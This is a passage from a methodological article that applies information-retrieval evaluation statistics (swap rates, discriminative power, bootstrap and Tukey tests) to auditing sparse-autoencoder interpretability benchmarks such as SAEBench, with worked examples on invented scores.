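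Li and Ni also recommend deciding before the analysis which variations to average over. They average over a setting only if its values are interchangeable and the result is not reported for a particular value. For example, they compare two small language models on ARC-Easy, the easier set of ARC's science questions. Llama-3.2-3B leads Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contains no solved examples but trails it by 16.6 points when the prompt contains two. On average, Qwen leads by 6.4 points, which hides the reversal. Under this rule, an auditor of SAEBench would average SCR scores over random seeds but report SCR top-10 and SCR top-500 separately, since the number of deleted latents is part of what each score means.

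## Swap rates: whether the ranking survives a change of tasks

Reseeding leaves a benchmark's tasks unchanged, so a method's score can barely vary across seeds while its rank still depends on which tasks the designers chose. Retrieval researchers measure this dependence with the swap rate, which is how often two systems change order on a different sample of topics. An auditor can compute a swap rate for interpretability methods without new experiments if the per-task scores are available.

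### The procedure

1. Split the tasks at random into two halves that share no task.
2. Average each method's scores over each half.
3. For every pair of methods, record which one leads on the first half and by how much.
4. Check which one leads on the second half, and count a reversal if the order has changed.
5. Repeat with many new random splits.
6. Group the comparisons by the size of the gap on the first half, and divide the reversals in each group by the comparisons in it.

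The result is a table of error rates by gap size. The auditor picks a tolerable error rate, often 5%, and looks for the gap above which reversals stay below that rate. This gap serves the same purpose as the minimum reliable difference, but it also accounts for the choice of tasks.

Extra splits make the estimate smoother, but they add no new tasks. Six tasks can be split in half in only ten ways, so a thousand splits contain no more information than those ten. The error rates also apply to a benchmark half the size of the real one, and the full benchmark should be more stable.

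### How retrieval researchers developed it

Researchers have long disagreed about how many topics a test collection needs. In 1976, Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen thought that fewer than 75 topics were of little use, 250 were usually enough, and 1,000 were sometimes needed. *A few good topics*, by Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson (2009), recounts these estimates and the experiments that followed. TREC's main collections had only 50 topics a year, so in practice researchers had to ask what conclusions 50 topics could support.

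Justin Zobel provided early evidence in 1998, finding that results on one set of 25 topics predicted retrieval systems' relative performance on another 25 reasonably well. The study was mainly about how far down each topic's results assessors should judge.

Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, defined an error rate for comparisons between retrieval methods. They compared nine methods on 21 sets of queries that worded the same topics differently. For each pair of methods, they counted how often each one won, treating scores within a chosen percentage of each other as ties. They took the more frequent winner as correct and counted the other method's wins as errors. They concluded that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 is better.

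They also found that metrics differ in reliability. The average error rate for precision at 30 was about twice that for average precision. For precision at 10, which was common in research on web search, they advised using many more than 50 queries or requiring a very large difference between methods.

The six-step procedure is essentially the one that Voorhees and Buckley used two years later. A collection of 50 topics can supply two non-overlapping sets of at most 25, so they measured error rates directly up to that size and extrapolated to larger sets. With 25 topics, two systems had to differ by 0.08 to 0.09 in mean average precision to keep the error rate under 5%. With 50 topics, the extrapolated gap was 0.05 to 0.06. These gaps were larger than they had expected.

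The extrapolation is close to what elementary statistics predicts. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of topics, so doubling the topics should divide the necessary gap by about 1.41, reducing it from 8–9 points to 5.7–6.4. An interpretability auditor can reuse this rule but not the gaps themselves, which depend on the metric and on how much the systems' relative performance varies from topic to topic.

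The error rates of 2000 and 2002 also measure different things. Suppose method A beats method B on 90% of task samples. The 2000 rate is the share of samples won by the less frequent winner, which is 10%. The 2002 rate is how often two independent samples have different winners, which is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. An auditor who quotes an "error rate" therefore needs to define it.

### A worked example with six tasks

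Suppose three methods have these invented scores on six tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 60 | 74 | 68 | 55 | 73 | 66 |
| B | 61 | 56 | 73 | 69 | 57 | 74 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 70 | 65 | 50 | 72 | 62 |
| A's lead over B | 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

C scores lowest on every task, so it ranks last in every split. A and B each win three tasks, but A's wins on tasks 1 and 2 are larger than any of B's. There are ten ways to divide the tasks into two sets of three.

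| Half with task 1 | A's lead | Other half | A's lead | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.3 | 4, 5, 6 | −1.3 | yes |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.7 | 3, 5, 6 | −0.7 | yes |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2.3 | 3, 4, 6 | −0.3 | yes |
| 1, 2, 6 | 2.7 | 3, 4, 5 | −0.7 | yes |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1.7 | 2, 5, 6 | 0.3 | no |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.3 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.7 | no |
| 1, 3, 6 | 1.7 | 2, 4, 5 | 0.3 | no |
| 1, 4, 5 | 0.7 | 2, 3, 6 | 1.3 | no |
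| 1, 4, 6 | 1.0 | 2, 3, 5 | 1.0 | no |
| 1, 5, 6 | 0.7 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.3 | no |

A and B reverse order between the two halves in four of the ten splits, a swap rate of 40%. In all four, tasks 1 and 2 are in the same half. An auditor should look at what those two tasks have in common before concluding that A is the better method.

The last step groups the comparisons by gap. If each half serves once as the first half, every pair of methods contributes 20 comparisons.

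| Gap on the first half | Reversals, A and B only | Reversals, all three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 point | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 1 to under 2 points | 1 of 8 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 points or more | 4 of 4 | 4 of 42 |

In the right-hand column, reversals become rarer as the gap grows, which looks reasonable. The column for A and B alone looks absurd because the largest leads always reverse.

The cause is that A leads B by 1 point over all six tasks, so its leads on the two halves must average 1. If A leads by 3.3 on one half, it must trail by 1.3 on the other (2 − 3.3 = −1.3). Any lead above 2 points on one half guarantees a reversal. If A and B had the same overall average, every split would reverse them unless it produced an exact tie, whereas two independent samples of tasks would disagree at most half the time. Combining the pairs hid this problem because the comparisons with C added 38 cases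 without a reversal.

Mark Sanderson and Justin Zobel objected in 2005 that the two sets in the disjoint-halves method are not independent, because topics that favour one system and land in the first set are no longer available for the second. They argued that earlier work had overestimated the error, and they treated the rate from disjoint sets as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they drew the second set from all the topics, including those already used in the first. Shared topics make the two sets agree more often than fresh samples would.

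The six tasks illustrate both bounds. Of the 20 possible sets of three tasks, A leads on 16 and B on four. Two sets drawn independently from these 20 have different leaders 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, compared with 40% for disjoint halves. If there were an unlimited supply of tasks on which A's lead took the six values in the table equally often, two new samples of three tasks would have different leaders 36% of the time, which lies between the bounds.

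If designers draw a benchmark's tasks at random from a large population, its two halves are independent samples, and the errors in the upper bound average out over many such benchmarks. But an auditor usually has only one benchmark, with hand-picked tasks, so it makes sense to report both figures.

A rough formula extends the estimate to larger benchmarks. Let μ be the true average gap between two methods and σ the standard deviation of the gap from task to task. If the average gap over *n* tasks follows a normal distribution, with Φ as the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a sample puts the methods in the wrong order is

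*p* = Φ(−μ√*n*/σ),

and two independent samples disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For A and B, the estimates are μ = 1 and σ = 2.9. The formula gives a swap rate of 40% for three tasks and 32% for six, and the rate drops to 5% at about 32 tasks. But six tasks are not enough to establish that the true gap is 1 point, so the figure of 32 is only useful for planning.

### Good and bad subsets of topics

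The average swap rate hides large differences between subsets. Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson searched a collection of 50 topics for the subsets that best and worst reproduced the full ranking of systems. According to *Fewer Topics?*, by Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues, the best six topics gave a Kendall's tau above 0.8 with the full ranking, while an average subset needed 22 topics to do as well.

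Roitero and colleagues repeated the search on larger collections, including one with 1,153 topics. Checking every subset was impossible, so they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters promising subsets and keeps the better ones. In the largest collection, they found a subset of around 500 topics whose ranking had a tau of 0 with the ranking from all topics. The worst subset they found with about 900 topics had a tau of only 0.5.

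A random draw is unlikely to produce such a subset, since the search looked for bad ones. But interpretability researchers choose their tasks deliberately. Someone who tries a new method on many datasets and reports the ones where it does well is running a similar search, perhaps without meaning to, and a large number of tasks doesn't protect against this.

The best subsets are also less useful than they look. The search for them needs every system's score on every topic, so it can identify six good topics only after someone has scored all 50. Those six might not correctly rank systems outside the panel.

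Another problem is that a subset is part of the full set, so the two rankings have to converge as the subset grows. Roitero and colleagues criticise earlier studies of 50-topic collections for this. In the six-task example, half of the benchmark ranks A and B differently from the whole in four of 20 cases (20%), but differently from the other half in 40% of cases. The comparison between halves is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know how well the ranking would hold up on new tasks.

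Later estimates of the number of topics needed are higher. Roitero and colleagues cite an estimate of nearly 150 from statistical work in 2008 and one of about 200 or more from work by Tetsuya Sakai. A 2006 study found that the number depends on how similar the two systems are, much as a benchmark's reliability depends on the panel.

### Changing the documents

Retrieval researchers have also kept the topics and changed the documents. In an earlier experiment, Sanderson and co-workers split collections by source, such as the *Financial Times* and the *Congressional Record*, and found that the systems' ranking changed much more than chance would explain. But the parts differed in size and in how many relevant documents they held, so the reason was unclear.

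Jones, Turpin and colleagues (2014), in *Size and Source Matter*, removed one of these explanations. They divided the irrelevant documents by source and added all the relevant documents to each part. Each system therefore had to find the same documents in every part, and only the irrelevant documents differed. The systems were 16 ranking formulas in one search engine, which makes 120 pairs.

They measured agreement only on differences that were statistically significant. For two parts of a collection, let *S* be the number of pairs in which both parts significantly favour the same system, *R* the number in which they significantly favour opposite systems, and *N* the number in which only one part shows a significant difference. Then

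agreement = 2*S* / (2*S* + 2*R* + *N*).

Suppose *S* is 40, *R* is 2 and *N* is 50. Agreement is then 80/134, or about 60%, although only two pairs reverse. Most of the disagreement comes from differences that appear in only one part, so low agreement does not necessarily mean a high swap rate.

Across five years of TREC data, the average agreement between one source and the others ranged from 8% to 74%, with a median of 62%. The lowest figure was for the *Congressional Record* in TREC-6, where Kendall's tau averaged about 0, so its ranking of the 16 formulas was unrelated to the rankings from the other sources. The same source averaged 53% agreement in TREC-5, so agreement depends on the topics as well as the source.

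Differences in size explained some of the disagreement. When Jones and colleagues formed parts at random instead of by source, parts of equal size agreed well. Agreement fell as the sizes diverged, but it generally stayed higher than the agreement between sources. Two sources of similar size, the *Los Angeles Times* and the FBIS collection, agreed on only 28%, 68% and 71% of significant differences in three different years.

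Changing the metric usually mattered less than changing the source. Jones and colleagues compared average precision with nDCG on the same documents, and in all but three cases the two metrics agreed more than different sources did.

By analogy, this experiment suggests an easy test for sparse probing, though the test does not come from a published audit. A French-detection task needs French texts and texts in other languages. An auditor could keep the same French texts and draw the others first from news articles, then parliamentary debates, then computer code. If the ranking of the SAEs changes, the score depends heavily on which texts the classifier must distinguish from French. A benchmark with only one source of negative examples would not reveal this.

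### Resampling an interpretability benchmark

The sae-probes suite is a natural choice for the standard procedure because its 113 datasets can be split into two sets of 56, with one left over. Chanin has released the code and trained SAEs from the audit, and scoring one SAE on the suite takes 5 to 15 minutes once the language model's activations are stored. An auditor would need to keep the 113 separate scores for each SAE, because the published averages are not enough to calculate a swap rate.

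Other parts of SAEBench have too few datasets for the procedure to work well. The default sparse-probing metric uses five, which can be split into two and three in ten ways. SCR and TPP use two datasets each, so only one split is possible, with a single dataset on each side.

SCR's two datasets contain eight smaller tasks, but dividing the tasks rather than the datasets would put tasks from the same collection of biographies in both halves. An SAE that happens to suit biographies would then do well in both, and the swap rate would come out too low. Keeping each source whole makes the estimate less precise but avoids this bias. The same question arises for the default sparse-probing metric, for which Chanin counts five datasets in the main text and eight in an appendix. At least one of the eight is a numbered subset of professions from the biographies, so the two counts may use different units.

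More datasets would help most if they came from different sources. Chanin recommends increasing both the number and the variety of datasets, which fits the retrieval results.

An auditor can also resample things that have no direct counterpart in a topic set.

**Base models.** Researchers train an SAE for one language model and cannot move it to another, but they can train every SAE variant again on a second model and compare the rankings. Results can change with the base model. For example, as noted earlier, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR when the base model was Pythia-160M. Retraining every variant takes a lot of compute. Researchers would also have to prepare new cities and prompts for SAEBench's version of RAVEL, because the existing ones were written specifically for Gemma-2-2B.

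Automated interpretability averages scores across 1,000 latents, and an auditor can draw a new sample of them. Each SAE has its own latents, so two SAEs can't be scored on the same sample. When two SAEs share a dataset, a difficult label lowers both scores, so it affects the gap less than an unlucky draw of latents, which lowers only one. This hardly matters when the gap is large. Chanin's two Gemma Scope SAEs average 0.839 and 0.820, a gap nearly four times the standard deviation of the difference, so new latents would almost never reverse their order.

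**Circuit tasks.** The four tasks of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark allow only three even splits. In the earlier comparison of its two multiple-choice tasks, four of 21 pairs changed order, which is a swap rate of 19% with one task on each side. The formula for larger samples would predict a lower rate for averages over several tasks, but only if the tasks resemble random draws from some population. These four probably don't, because the designers chose them to cover very different behaviours.

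Chanin cites work by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues, who found that averaging over different subsets of SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, substantially reorders language models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* reports an experiment closer to the retrieval procedure, in which 12 benchmarks were randomly divided into two sets of six, 500 times. The top model changed in 92% of the splits, and on average 2.83 of the top five models dropped out of the top five.

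The 92% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it concerns the winner among at least 148 models, many of them nearly tied, rather than the order of a typical pair. Fewer of the top five models changed than the roughly 4.8 expected if the halves had nothing in common, so the first six benchmarks do predict a good deal about the other six. The halves also share no benchmarks, which inflates reversals most when models are nearly tied overall. In simulations under several assumptions about abilities that the benchmarks miss, the swap rate for the top two models was between 38% and 49%, so the ranking of that pair was only slightly better than a coin toss.

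### Winners that change with the training seed

Training seeds can also be resampled, and the SAEBench audit has direct evidence on this. For each of the 34 metrics on the Matryoshka panel, Chanin found the best of the four variants under every training seed and counted how many different variants won.

Nine metrics had a different winner on each of the three seeds. They include SCR top-10, TPP top-10 and the default sparse probing with *k* = 1. A researcher who trained each variant once and used one of these metrics could have recommended any of three variants, depending on the seed.

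This is not strong evidence against the nine metrics, because random winners would show the same pattern more often. With four variants, the probability that three random picks are all different is 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, so about 13 of 34 metrics should show this pattern by chance. Chanin therefore treats the count as an illustration of how little the variants affect these scores, not as independent evidence. The full set of counts is more informative.

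| Different winners across three seeds | Metrics in the audit | Expected from random winners |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 2.1 |
| Two | 16 | 19.1 |
| Three | 9 | 12.8 |

The excess is in the top row, where nine metrics picked out the same variant every time, compared with about two expected by chance. But these nine are not independent. Most of them measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how well the language model works with the reconstruction, so they would tend to agree anyway. The audit's text also lists one of the nine as an overall sparse-probing score, while its table lists it as a measure of the language model's loss.

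If a single metric has the same winner on three seeds, that is weak evidence, since with four variants it happens by chance one time in 16. Agreement on the complete order is much stronger evidence, because three random rankings of four variants are identical only one time in 576. Each of the four basic measurements of reconstruction and activity gave the same complete order on all three seeds.

At the low end, the average Spearman's rho between seeds was −0.20 for SCR top-10 and −0.33 for TPP top-20. With so few variants and seeds, random rankings produce an average below zero about 55% of the time and below −0.33 about 27% of the time, so these values don't show that the ranking systematically reverses.

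Comparing only the winners also ignores the rest of the ranking. sae-probes with *k* = 1 distinguishes the variants better than most quality metrics do, yet its winner changed on one of the three seeds. This can happen when two good variants are nearly tied and the others are clearly worse. Counting reversals for all six pairs of variants would distinguish such a near-tie from a ranking that is random throughout.

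A variant can rank first on every seed and still be the wrong choice. The same variant scored highest on TPP top-500 on every seed, but scores on this metric fall as training continues, so that variant had only deteriorated the least. Stable metrics can also produce conflicting rankings. The variant that draws one subset size per training step always scored better on the reconstruction measurements, while the one that draws two always scored better on sae-probes with *k* = 5.

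## Discriminative power: how many pairs of methods a metric can tell apart

Retrieval researchers also measure a metric's discriminative power, which is the share of system pairs whose difference under the metric is statistically significant. This measure uses all the topics together, so an auditor doesn't have to split the benchmark in half as they would to measure a swap rate. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so if 27 differ significantly, the metric's discriminative power is 0.6. A metric with more power needs fewer topics to reach a conclusion, which saves money when people have to judge documents for every topic.

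### Testing one pair

The simplest version uses a paired t test. For two methods, let *d̄* be the average gap between their scores over *n* tasks and *s* the standard deviation of the gap from task to task. Then

*t* = *d̄* / (*s*/√*n*).

The six-task table used earlier for swap rates gives these results for its three methods.

| Pair | Mean gap | *s* | *t* | p-value | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
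| A and B | 1 | 2.90 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 3.0 |
| A and C | 4 | 1.79 | 5.48 | 0.003 | 1.9 |
| B and C | 3 | 2.28 | 3.22 | 0.023 | 2.4 |

With six tasks, *t* must exceed 2.57 for significance at the 5% level. Two of the three pairs pass, so the discriminative power is 2/3. The last column gives the smallest average gap that would have passed, 2.57 × *s*/√*n*. It is larger for A and B (3.0 points) than for A and C (1.9 points) because the gap between A and B varies more across tasks than A's lead over C does.

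The 95% confidence interval for A's lead over B runs from −2 to 4 points, so the result does not show that they are equally good. A could easily be better than B by as much as it appears to be better than C. If the true lead is 1 point and *s* is 2.9, a benchmark would need about 68 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Soboroff (2014) describes confidence intervals as a robust alternative to significance tests. On several retrieval collections, the intervals contained the true average about as often as they should, except when systems performed very poorly.

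A benchmark can also have so many tasks that trivial gaps become significant. Suppose the gap between two SAEs has a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented value) across the 113 sae-probes datasets. An average accuracy gap of 0.01 would then be significant, even if no one would notice it in use. Sakai (2017), in *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes*, set out to search 1,055 papers for retrieval experiments with far too few or far too many topics, but soon found many that had no significance test.

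### The bootstrap procedure

Tetsuya Sakai introduced discriminative power in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap* (2006) as a less ad hoc replacement for swap rates. His procedure estimates significance by resampling the topics, so it does not assume that score gaps follow a normal distribution.

1. For one pair of systems, calculate the gap on every topic and the value of *t*.
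2. Subtract the average gap from each of these gaps. The shifted gaps average zero, as they would if the systems were equally good, but they vary as much as before.
3. Draw *n* shifted gaps at random, with replacement, and calculate *t* for this resample.
4. Repeat the draw 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of resamples in which *t* is at least as far from zero as the real value.
5. Do the same for every pair, and count the pairs whose p-value is below the chosen level.

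For B and C, the six gaps are 1, 1, 3, 4, 7 and 2. Subtracting their average of 3 leaves −2, −2, 0, 1, 4 and −1. One resample might be −2, 1, 4, 4, 0 and −1, with an average of 1 and a *t* of 0.97. That is smaller than the *t* of 3.22 for the original gaps, so this resample does not count as evidence against a difference between B and C.

The auditor can also use the same resamples to estimate how large a difference between two methods must be to be significant. For each pair, the auditor sorts the 1,000 values of *t* by absolute value, finds the 50th largest, which is the boundary of significance at the 5% level, and records the average gap in that resample. The largest such gap over all pairs is the estimated minimum difference. In the six-task example, the equivalent calculation with a t-test gives 3.0 points, from A and B. This threshold is cautious, since 2.4 points are enough for B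 and C.

Swap rates can provide a similar threshold, but only for half the topics, so researchers have to extrapolate to the full set. The bootstrap uses the full set directly. Sakai (2007), in *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, applied it to seven metrics on four data sets from NTCIR, a Japanese counterpart of TREC, and found that the results generally agreed with those of the older methods. The bootstrap model in *Statistical Precision of Information Retrieval Evaluation* also accurately predicted how well systems' results agreed between random halves of the TREC-6 document collection.

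Discriminative power also depends on the choice of panel. In Sakai (2007), *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, the panel has the best run from each of 15 teams, which makes 105 pairs. Sakai left out the teams' other runs because the experiment was about telling teams apart, and two runs from one team can be extremely similar. An auditor whose readers tune a single SAE design would want a panel of close variants instead.

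Instead of the bootstrap, an auditor can use a t test or a randomisation test, which shuffles scores between the two systems. Smucker, Allan and Carterette compared five significance tests on pairs of TREC runs and found little practical difference between these three. For a benchmark with only five or six tasks, the t test is probably better than the bootstrap, which would have few distinct gaps to draw from.

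### Testing all pairs at once

At a 5% significance level, a test of two equally good systems has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. A tutorial at DEIM (2023), a Japanese data engineering forum, illustrates how this risk grows over repeated tests with a wine cellar in which one bottle in 20 is sour. A customer who orders three bottles has a 14% chance of getting at least one sour bottle. If 15 systems were all equally good, separate tests of the 105 pairs would produce about five significant differences on average. The 129 runs in TREC-8 form 8,256 pairs, which would produce about 413 if the runs were all equally good.

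The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With three pairs, each must be significant at 1.67% instead of 5%, which raises the critical value of *t* from 2.57 to about 3.53. The difference between B and C is no longer significant, so discriminative power falls from 2/3 to 1/3. With 105 pairs, the level for each would be about 0.05%, which is often stricter than necessary because the tests are not independent. If A beats C easily, a system much like A probably does too.

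Tukey's honestly significant difference (HSD) test handles the overlap better. It asks how large the biggest gap in the whole panel would be if all the systems were equally good, and a pair must exceed what this biggest gap would reach 5% of the time. In its classical form, the test assumes normally distributed scores and one common level of noise. The randomised form replaces these assumptions with shuffling:

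1. Within each task, shuffle the scores among the methods.
2. Average each method's shuffled scores and record the gap between the highest and lowest averages.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. For each real pair, the p-value is the share of shuffles whose recorded gap is at least as large as the pair's real gap.

The six-task table has 46,656 possible shuffles, few enough to count them all. The p-value is 0.012 for A versus C and 0.12 for B versus C. The four approaches compare as follows.

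| Test at the 5% level | Significant pairs | Discriminative power |
|---|---|---|
| Separate t tests | A and C, B and C | 2/3 |
| Bonferroni correction | A and C | 1/3 |
| Classical Tukey HSD | A and C, B and C | 2/3 |
| Randomised Tukey HSD | A and C | 1/3 |

The classical test averages the noise over all three pairs and requires a gap of 2.6 points for each, and the gap between B and C is larger than that. The randomised test is stricter in this example because shuffling spreads C's low scores among the methods, which makes large gaps common even in the shuffled data. A very weak method in the panel can therefore make it harder to separate two good ones. When each pair is tested separately, the weak method only adds pairs that are easy to separate.

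Sakai (2013), in *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents*, found the randomised test substantially more conservative than separate bootstrap tests and recommended it whenever researchers have a whole set of runs. Discriminative power figures from different tests are therefore not comparable, and an auditor should report which test produced them.

The 5% level is also arbitrary. At 1%, separate t tests would give the six-task table a power of 1/3. The documentation for *Discpower* (Sakai, 2016), a toolkit for these calculations, recommends plotting the p-values of all pairs in order as a curve. A metric with a lower curve separates more pairs at every level. If two curves cross, the better metric depends on the level.

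### What gives a retrieval metric its power

Webber, Moffat and Zobel compared metrics on the runs from five years of TREC, using a separate t test for each pair of runs. Average discriminative power was 0.588 for precision at 10, 0.683 for average precision and 0.704 for nDCG, with the last two calculated over the top 1,000 results. They wanted to know why nDCG did so well.

Depth affected discriminative power more than the choice of metric did. On the TREC-8 runs, with both judging and scoring down to rank 100, the most powerful metric reached 0.716 and the least powerful 0.676, a gap of 0.040. Reducing the depth from 100 to 10 lowered their power by 0.056 and 0.073, respectively. Depth also affected how the systems were ranked: a metric's ranking at depth 10 was closer to other metrics' rankings at depth 10 than to its own at depth 1,000. At equal depth, nDCG still had slightly more discriminative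 power than the other metrics.

These levels of power would have been lower if the weak runs had been removed. Power also depends on the design of the experiment. With average precision, Webber and colleagues found significant differences in 72.5% of the TREC-8 pairs, whereas Voorhees's split-collection method gave 90%.

A metric can also lose discriminative power when its settings hide real differences. In nDCG, the base of the logarithm controls how soon the discount for lower ranks begins, and with base 10 it begins only after rank 10. For a topic with three relevant documents, a system then gets the same credit for placing one of them at rank 10 as at rank 3. In Sakai's experiments with the NTCIR runs, nDCG became less sensitive and less intuitive as the base increased. With base 100, its ranking of 30 runs had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.5 with the ranking by average precision.

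Chen and Sakai (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics*, studied such design choices more systematically. They treated a metric as two parts, a model of how far down the list a user reads and a rule for turning what the user has seen into a score. They combined six reading models with up to seven scoring rules and tested the resulting metrics on two collections, one with 39 runs on 80 topics and the other with 38 runs on 43 topics. They tested for significance using the randomised Tukey test with 2,000 shuffles.

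The rule that scores a list by the single best document the user has seen had the lowest discriminative power under four of the six reading models and the second lowest under a fifth. According to Chen and Sakai, this is because once the user has seen a document with the top grade, nothing further down the list can change the score, so many systems end up with similar scores. The rule also ranked systems less consistently than the standard rule. For precision at 10, the rankings from two random halves of the 80 topics had an average tau of 0.755 under the standard rule and 0.600 under the best-document rule. On the collection with 43 topics, the figures were 0.643 and 0.490.

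### Signal-to-noise ratios in SAEBench

Chanin's audit of SAEBench calculates a signal-to-noise ratio, a measure related to discriminative power, rather than discriminative power itself, for the panel of four deliberately different SAEs. Chanin averages each SAE's scores over its training snapshots, leaving out those from the first 100 million tokens, and takes the standard deviation of the four averages as the signal. For the noise, he fits a smooth curve to each SAE's scores during training and takes the standard deviation of the scores around the curve.

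The last column of the table, which is not in the audit, converts the ratio into the chance of ranking two SAEs in the wrong order from one snapshot of each. That chance is arctan(1/ratio)/π, assuming that both the SAEs' averages and the noise are normally distributed.

| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 | 2% |
| sae-probes, *k* = 1 to 16 | 5.4–6.6 | 5–6% |
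| Default sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 4.2 | 7% |
| SCR, top-2 to top-20 | 3.5–3.9 | 8–9% |
| Default sparse probing, *k* = 10 | 2.8 | 11% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 | 12% |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | 16% |
| SCR, top-50 to top-500 | 1.5 | 19% |
| RAVEL cause | 1.0 | 25% |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.7 | 31% |

Chanin describes choosing a winner from one snapshot as roughly a coin flip when the ratio is 2 or less. That is too pessimistic for a single pair with a ratio of 1.8, if the normal assumption is about right, but picking the best of four SAEs requires several comparisons to be correct. The results are still poor for SAEs that Chanin chose to be very different.

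Default sparse probing separates the SAEs less well with ten latents than with one, probably because a classifier can predict an easy label from ten latents of most SAEs, which brings their scores closer together. In retrieval, by contrast, metrics that use more of each result list usually have more power.

A high ratio and high discriminative power both suggest that a metric separates methods well, but they can disagree because the ratio describes the spread of the whole panel and discriminative power counts pairs. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and four SAEs have true scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10. The standard deviation of these scores is 5, so the ratio is 5, but three of the six pairs are tied, so discriminative power is at most 3/6. If the scores are 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10, the ratio is only 4.3, but every pair differs by more than 2.8 points, a gap that noise alone would exceed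 only 5% of the time when comparing two single scores.

The two measures also use different kinds of noise. Retrieval researchers measure how much a gap varies between topics, so a significant result should hold for new topics of the same sort. Chanin measures how much a score varies between snapshots on the same datasets. A metric could have a high ratio because one SAE happens to suit its five datasets, and you couldn't tell this from the ratio. Each SAE in this panel also comes from a single training run, so the signal includes chance differences between training runs.

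Finally, fitting the curve removes any steady trend from the noise. This is reasonable for a metric that rises as an SAE trains, but the same happens for a metric that steadily falls, so the ratio cannot show whether a metric moves in the right direction during training.

Nobody seems to have published discriminative power in the retrieval sense for SAEBench, but it would be simple to calculate for sae-probes. The 113 datasets would replace topics, and the auditor would run a randomised Tukey test on a table with one row per dataset and one column per SAE. Four SAEs make only six pairs, so a larger panel would be better. SAEBench's developers have published a results file for each of their SAEs, which Chanin used to check his own scores. An auditor could start from such files if they list each dataset's score separately. The datasets should also be reasonably independent, because ten built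 from the same texts do not provide ten separate pieces of evidence.

For SCR and TPP, the same calculation uses only two datasets, so the t test has one degree of freedom and a critical value of 12.7. If one SAE leads another by 0.10 on one dataset and by 0.06 on the other, *t* is 4, far below the critical value. Automated interpretability has no shared tasks to pair on, because every SAE has its own latents. An auditor would have to use an unpaired test that treats each SAE's latents as a separate sample.

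### Whether the metrics agree with each other

Two metrics with equal power may separate different pairs of methods or rank the same pair in opposite orders. The average rho between SAEBench metrics fell from 0.44 on the mixed panel to 0.08 on the Matryoshka panel. The averages cover the 30 metrics on the mixed panel and the 17 on the Matryoshka panel that had a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 1.

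If every metric were an equally noisy measurement of one underlying quality, an average rho of 0.44 would mean that each metric correlates with that quality at roughly 0.66, the square root of 0.44. An average rho of 0.08 would mean a correlation of about 0.28. Even on this generous assumption, someone comparing similar SAEs could therefore learn very little about overall quality from any single metric.

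Chanin also points to contradictions within one family of metrics. On the Matryoshka panel, default sparse probing with *k* = 1 and with *k* = 10 have a rho of −0.4. This is weak evidence, because two random rankings of four SAEs have a rho of −0.4 or lower 37.5% of the time. The low average over 17 metrics is better evidence than any single negative value, although many of the metrics are variants of one another, so they are not independent observations.

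Low agreement has at least two possible causes. The four variants may be so close in quality that noise determines most of the rankings, or the metrics may measure different things. Both seem to contribute. Most metrics ranked the variants differently from one training seed to the next, which suggests noise. But a few metrics gave stable results that conflict with each other, and more seeds would not remove that disagreement.

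### A metric that ranks systems by name

Webber and colleagues object that a metric that ranked systems by name would be perfectly consistent and highly discriminative, but useless for finding the better system. Their objection applies to every test of this kind. In the six-task example, such a metric might give A three points, B two and C one on every task. The gaps would never vary, so every pair would differ significantly at any level, with or without a correction, and the swap rate and reseed noise would both be zero.

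The objection is correct, and it rules out choosing a metric by its discriminative power alone. It also applies to less absurd cases. Standard average precision divides by the number of known relevant documents, even if the evaluation stops before a system could have returned them all. If assessors know of 60 relevant documents and the evaluation stops at rank 10, a perfect list scores only 1/6. Judging more documents can reveal more relevant ones, which lowers the maximum score further and narrows the range of possible scores. Webber and colleagues found that judging more documents reduced the metric's discriminative power at a fixed evaluation depth. A researcher who maximised power would therefore have collected fewer judgments.

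They also tested whether nDCG's discriminative power came from an artefact. TREC assessors usually judged only the top 100 results of each contributing run, but researchers scored runs down to rank 1,000. The unnormalised form of nDCG puts 82% of its weight on ranks 101 to 1,000. Similar systems bring each other's documents into the pool of judged documents, so they might receive credit at those ranks that an unusual system would not. The effect on the overall ranking seemed small. When assessors' judgments covered only the top 10 results, scoring down to rank 100 produced a ranking that had a tau of 0.939 with the one from full judgments to that depth. But some of the best runs, in which people had helped with the search and found many relevant documents that no other run returned, did worse under deep scoring. One that ranked second at shallower depths fell to the middle at the standard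 depth of 1,000.

Discriminative power is still useful for detecting noisy metrics, and it can settle the choice between two metrics that rank systems in nearly the same way. Low power on a panel of clearly different methods is a defect, because even a valid metric is of little help if its noise hides the differences. Chen and Sakai used power to compare versions of expected reciprocal rank, a metric that models a user who stops after finding a satisfying document. Replacing its scoring rule with one based on the average gain per document inspected increased its power and left the ranking of systems similar.

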